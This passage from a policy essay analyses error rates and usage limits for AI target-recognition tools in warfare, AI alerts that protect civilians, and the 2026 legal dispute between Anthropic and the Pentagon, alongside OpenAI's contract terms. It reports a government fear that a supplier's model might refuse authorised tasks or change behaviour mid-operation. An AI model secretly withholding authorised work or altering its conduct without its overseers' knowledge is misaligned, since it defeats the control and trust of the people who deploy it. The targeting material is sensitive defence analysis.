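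If testers instead tried the tool on about 1,800 independent civilian objects in similar towns and found no false alarms, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate would fall to about 0.17%. At least 90% of reviewed nominations should then be right. The operator could let the tool nominate in the town at that threshold, with an independent second source to bring confidence above 94%. The calculation still assumes that the tool finds 30% of the military objects and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors. If a drill showed that reviewers caught only half of the errors, the test would need about 4,500 civilian objects to support the same 90% figure. Another 10,000 images from the farmland would not change the decision.

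### What the limits cost

If the tool is used only for search in the town, analysts see 90 military objects but can confirm only those for which they find other evidence. The rest may later be used to kill people. David Deptula, a retired general who led US air operations early in the Afghan war, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that US forces had passed up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar because of restrictive rules. "How many people died because we didn't take them out that night?" he asked. He also said that in 2015 planners in the campaign against Islamic State in Syria could wait more than 45 days for approval of a target, because some attacks required complete certainty that no civilian would be harmed.

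Requiring complete certainty means accepting any delay, however harmful, to avoid even the smallest risk, and few commanders would defend that in all cases. But Deptula's examples concern who had to approve a strike and how much risk to bystanders was acceptable. Limiting a perception tool to search would not have stopped anyone from attacking a leader they had identified by other means.

Danger to a force's own troops is a stronger reason for flexibility, since they may be killed if the force does not attack. But when people are under fire, the evidence usually comes from the shooting rather than from a detector. Houston Cantwell, a retired brigadier general, described escorting an Army convoy in Afghanistan in 2010 when fighters in a town opened fire on it. He could lawfully have bombed the buildings, but he and his wingman held back because they feared killing civilians and the fire did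 not seem to be hitting anyone. A gunship with more suitable weapons arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the positions. Having another way to act greatly reduced the risk of holding back, so an operator who imposes limits should also arrange alternatives.

Deptula doubts that tools for checking civilian surroundings would be useful in a war with China, where he expects thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day, such as an invasion fleet in the Taiwan Strait. Limits by location already account for much of this, because they can permit broad use of a tool at sea and narrow use over a port. A Defense Department official told the magazine that speed in such a war would greatly increase the risk to civilians, and that jamming could send weapons off course. Limits on recognition would not prevent that kind of error.

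The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 makes a more general argument for speed. *When the court said Orwellian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes it as stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That may be true of some uses, such as sorting supply requests, but as a general rule it leaves out how often the tool is wrong and the consequences of its mistakes. The example shows that the same tool can need very different limits in two places.

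The most important objection to limiting a tool is that people may do worse without it. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites research on more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan. People made most of those identifications without machine learning, so taking a tool away does not guarantee fewer mistakes.

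Search-only use keeps much of the tool's benefit. If analysts spent 98 hours on 585 objects picked at random from the town, about 6 of those objects would be military, compared with 90 on the tool's list. But if a fair comparison in similar towns showed that analysts working from other evidence attacked more civilian objects than the tool and its reviewers would, the search-only limit would be causing harm and the operator should change it.

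Care and military success don't always conflict. Crootof cites research that found more special operations missions succeeded as civilian harm fell. This doesn't prove that care caused the success, because better intelligence would both reduce civilian harm and help missions succeed.

### Using AI to protect civilians

A perception tool can also look for reasons to stop an attack. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, drew on an analysis of several thousand real incidents at CNA, a US research organisation, to ask where existing techniques could help. They suggest four uses to start with:

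- alerting crews to people who enter a target area while the crew is concentrating on the target;
- comparing the images behind an estimate of civilian harm with newer ones, to reveal changes such as extra cars beside a building;
- noticing that a crew which was following a hostile vehicle is now following a different one;
- recognising the red cross, red crescent and other protective symbols.

Each of these addresses a failure that a more precise weapon cannot fix. As Lewis and Ilachinski point out, a precision-guided bomb does not protect civilians whom the attacker has mistaken for a military target.

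False alarms also matter much less in this role. Suppose civilians walk into the target area in 50 of 1,000 planned strikes, and an alert detects 90% of these cases but also sounds in 20% of the other strikes. It gives 45 correct warnings and 190 false ones, so 81% of them are wrong. An operator could still reasonably permit the alert in the same town where the operator forbids the tool to nominate targets, because a wrong warning only makes someone check again.

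Crews may take the absence of an alert as a sign that the area is clear. If a crew alone would notice civilians in 30 of the 50 cases, and its misses are independent of the alert's, the two together would notice them in 48. If the crew stops looking and the alert's detection rate falls to 30% over jungle, the alert would detect civilians in only 15 cases, half as many as the crew would without the software. The permission should therefore state that the absence of an alert is never evidence that no civilians are present.

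The evidence for these uses is promising but thin. Lewis and Ilachinski examined a drone strike in Kabul and concluded that several of their proposals might have helped to avert the deaths, but they did so after the event, knowing what the crew had missed. They also mention Australian field experiments that showed recognising protective symbols was useful, but they give no error rates in their summary. They describe their work as a first step. Maven detected the shepherd faster than an analyst had, which is encouraging but is only one example.

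Companies are now selling such functions. In 2025, Palantir demonstrated software that marks civilians in images and lets the user confirm or reject each detection before it is included in a check of the surroundings. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns for fewer civilian casualties, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI could help armed forces improve their record. She also saw a tension between AI's speed and the time needed to assess who lives near a target.

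Opinio Juris is more sceptical. It cites a count by Airwars of nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran during the first 40 days of the war, and argues that the public evidence for claims of AI-enabled precision is poor. The count cannot show how many people would have died without AI. To find out whether an alert helps, an armed force could show its warnings to crews in a randomly chosen half of missions and run it silently in the other half. Doing this in training, with actors or recorded video, would put no one at risk.

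### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also limit how its product is used, through its contract or the product's design. The best-known attempt concerns Anthropic's Claude, which US defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. Much of the public information about the negotiations comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

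In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions.

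Anthropic's chief executive replied in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He called partly autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and said that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. But he objected that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. He said the department had not accepted the company's offer to work together on improving reliability.

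The Pentagon objected to a company having any say because, in its view, a supplier that can forbid a lawful use holds a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, added in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* gives the most persuasive version of the argument about control, which is that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

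On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon then formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two different laws. Two courts, each ruling on a different law, have since reached opposite results.

In August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She found it undisputed that the company cannot access, change or shut down a model once the government has deployed it. She also noted that Michael had written to Amodei the day after the designation that "we are very close here". Her order left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

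In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority found that the department reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered authorised. The majority held that the company's motives were irrelevant, though it did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had by then abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate a deployed model. The majority considered it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Judge Karen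 LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every contractor (Channel NewsAsia, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

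The Pentagon has been replacing Claude. Vincent (2026) reported the plan in September in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said on CNBC on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities". He also said the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a broader set of limits than the two Anthropic had refused to drop.

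Neither ruling decides whether Claude is reliable enough to select targets. Even if the Pentagon is right that elected officials should make military decisions, Anthropic may still be right that its model is unfit for that task. An operator should treat Anthropic's warning as evidence about the product, whoever wins in court.

How much weight Amodei's statement deserves is debatable. Crootof argues that military contractors normally have every reason to exaggerate what their products can do, so a public admission of unreliability is believable. Anthropic's case is slightly different, because its reputation for caution may attract other customers. Amodei's statement contains no error rates, but the Vals AI experiment, in which a commercial Claude model often marked the school in Minab as a military target, supports his warning.

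### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the day after Trump's order. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it lists a ban on directing autonomous weapons among its "red lines" and argues that its safeguards are stronger than Anthropic's.

| Point | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Most restrictions dropped | "All lawful purposes" |
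| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of such weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| Enforcement | Contract only | Contract, use through the cloud only, OpenAI's own safety software and cleared staff |
| Target recommendations to a person | Outside the two restrictions | Allowed if lawful, but the model may not take over decisions that require human approval |

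OpenAI's ban on autonomous weapons is much weaker than the company's summary suggests. It applies only where law or policy already requires human control, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human operator in the loop. A weapon that passed the directive's senior review could therefore fall outside the ban.

The company says the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so later changes cannot loosen them. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that this appears to be wrong, given the published wording, Supreme Court precedent and the leading treatise on American contract law. This matters in practice because the White House ordered an update of the directive in June.

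OpenAI's technical limits may matter more than its wording. A model that runs only in the cloud cannot guide a drone whose link has failed, though a drone with a working link could in principle consult it. OpenAI also says its own software can check that users respect the red lines. By contrast, the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's policy for military users was purely contractual and that the company could not see how they used its model. Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked memorandum to his staff, but he was not a neutral judge because OpenAI is a competitor.

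Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised the same concerns. Palantir's approach differs from both companies' terms because its software requires a check of civilian surroundings but lets the customer set the radius and choose the data.

### Whether suppliers' terms reach decision support

Sarah Shoker and Jessica Dorsey argue in Opinio Juris that the companies' red lines set a remarkably low bar. They say the companies' focus on weapons that act without people draws attention away from tools that already help people find, rank and approve targets.

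The criticism is largely right. Amodei's statement lists intelligence analysis and operational planning among Claude's existing uses, and according to Freedom Bunker the US military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. If a model marked a school as a target and an officer approved the target after 20 seconds, neither of Anthropic's restrictions would apply. OpenAI's terms come a little closer to covering this case, because they forbid the model to take over a decision that requires human approval. But an officer who approves every recommendation without reviewing it has still formally made the decision.

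Suppliers have a reason to treat autonomous weapons separately, since nobody can catch the tool's mistake before the weapon attacks. They also lack most of the information they would need to set a limit on decision support. OpenAI cannot know what share of the lorries in a particular town are military, how old the target records are or how many nominations each reviewer handles. A general ban on recommending targets would also forbid uses on open ground or at sea, where the tool might make fewer mistakes than people. Crootof concludes that private companies are a structurally insufficient check, and that the Pentagon should fix its own process for choosing targets.

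Suppliers could still do more than prohibit certain uses, without gaining a veto over operations. A contract could require the company to state where and on which classes of object it has tested the model, to report error rates for civilian objects separately, and to give notice before replacing the model. It could also require the software to withhold a label when the camera angle or weather is outside the tested range.

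The Pentagon could use such results in its existing approval process. The California court found that the department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, without Anthropic's supervision, and that a deployed model does not change by itself. If those tests included towns, an operator could specify the places and object classes permitted for each version, and withdraw those permissions when a new version arrives.
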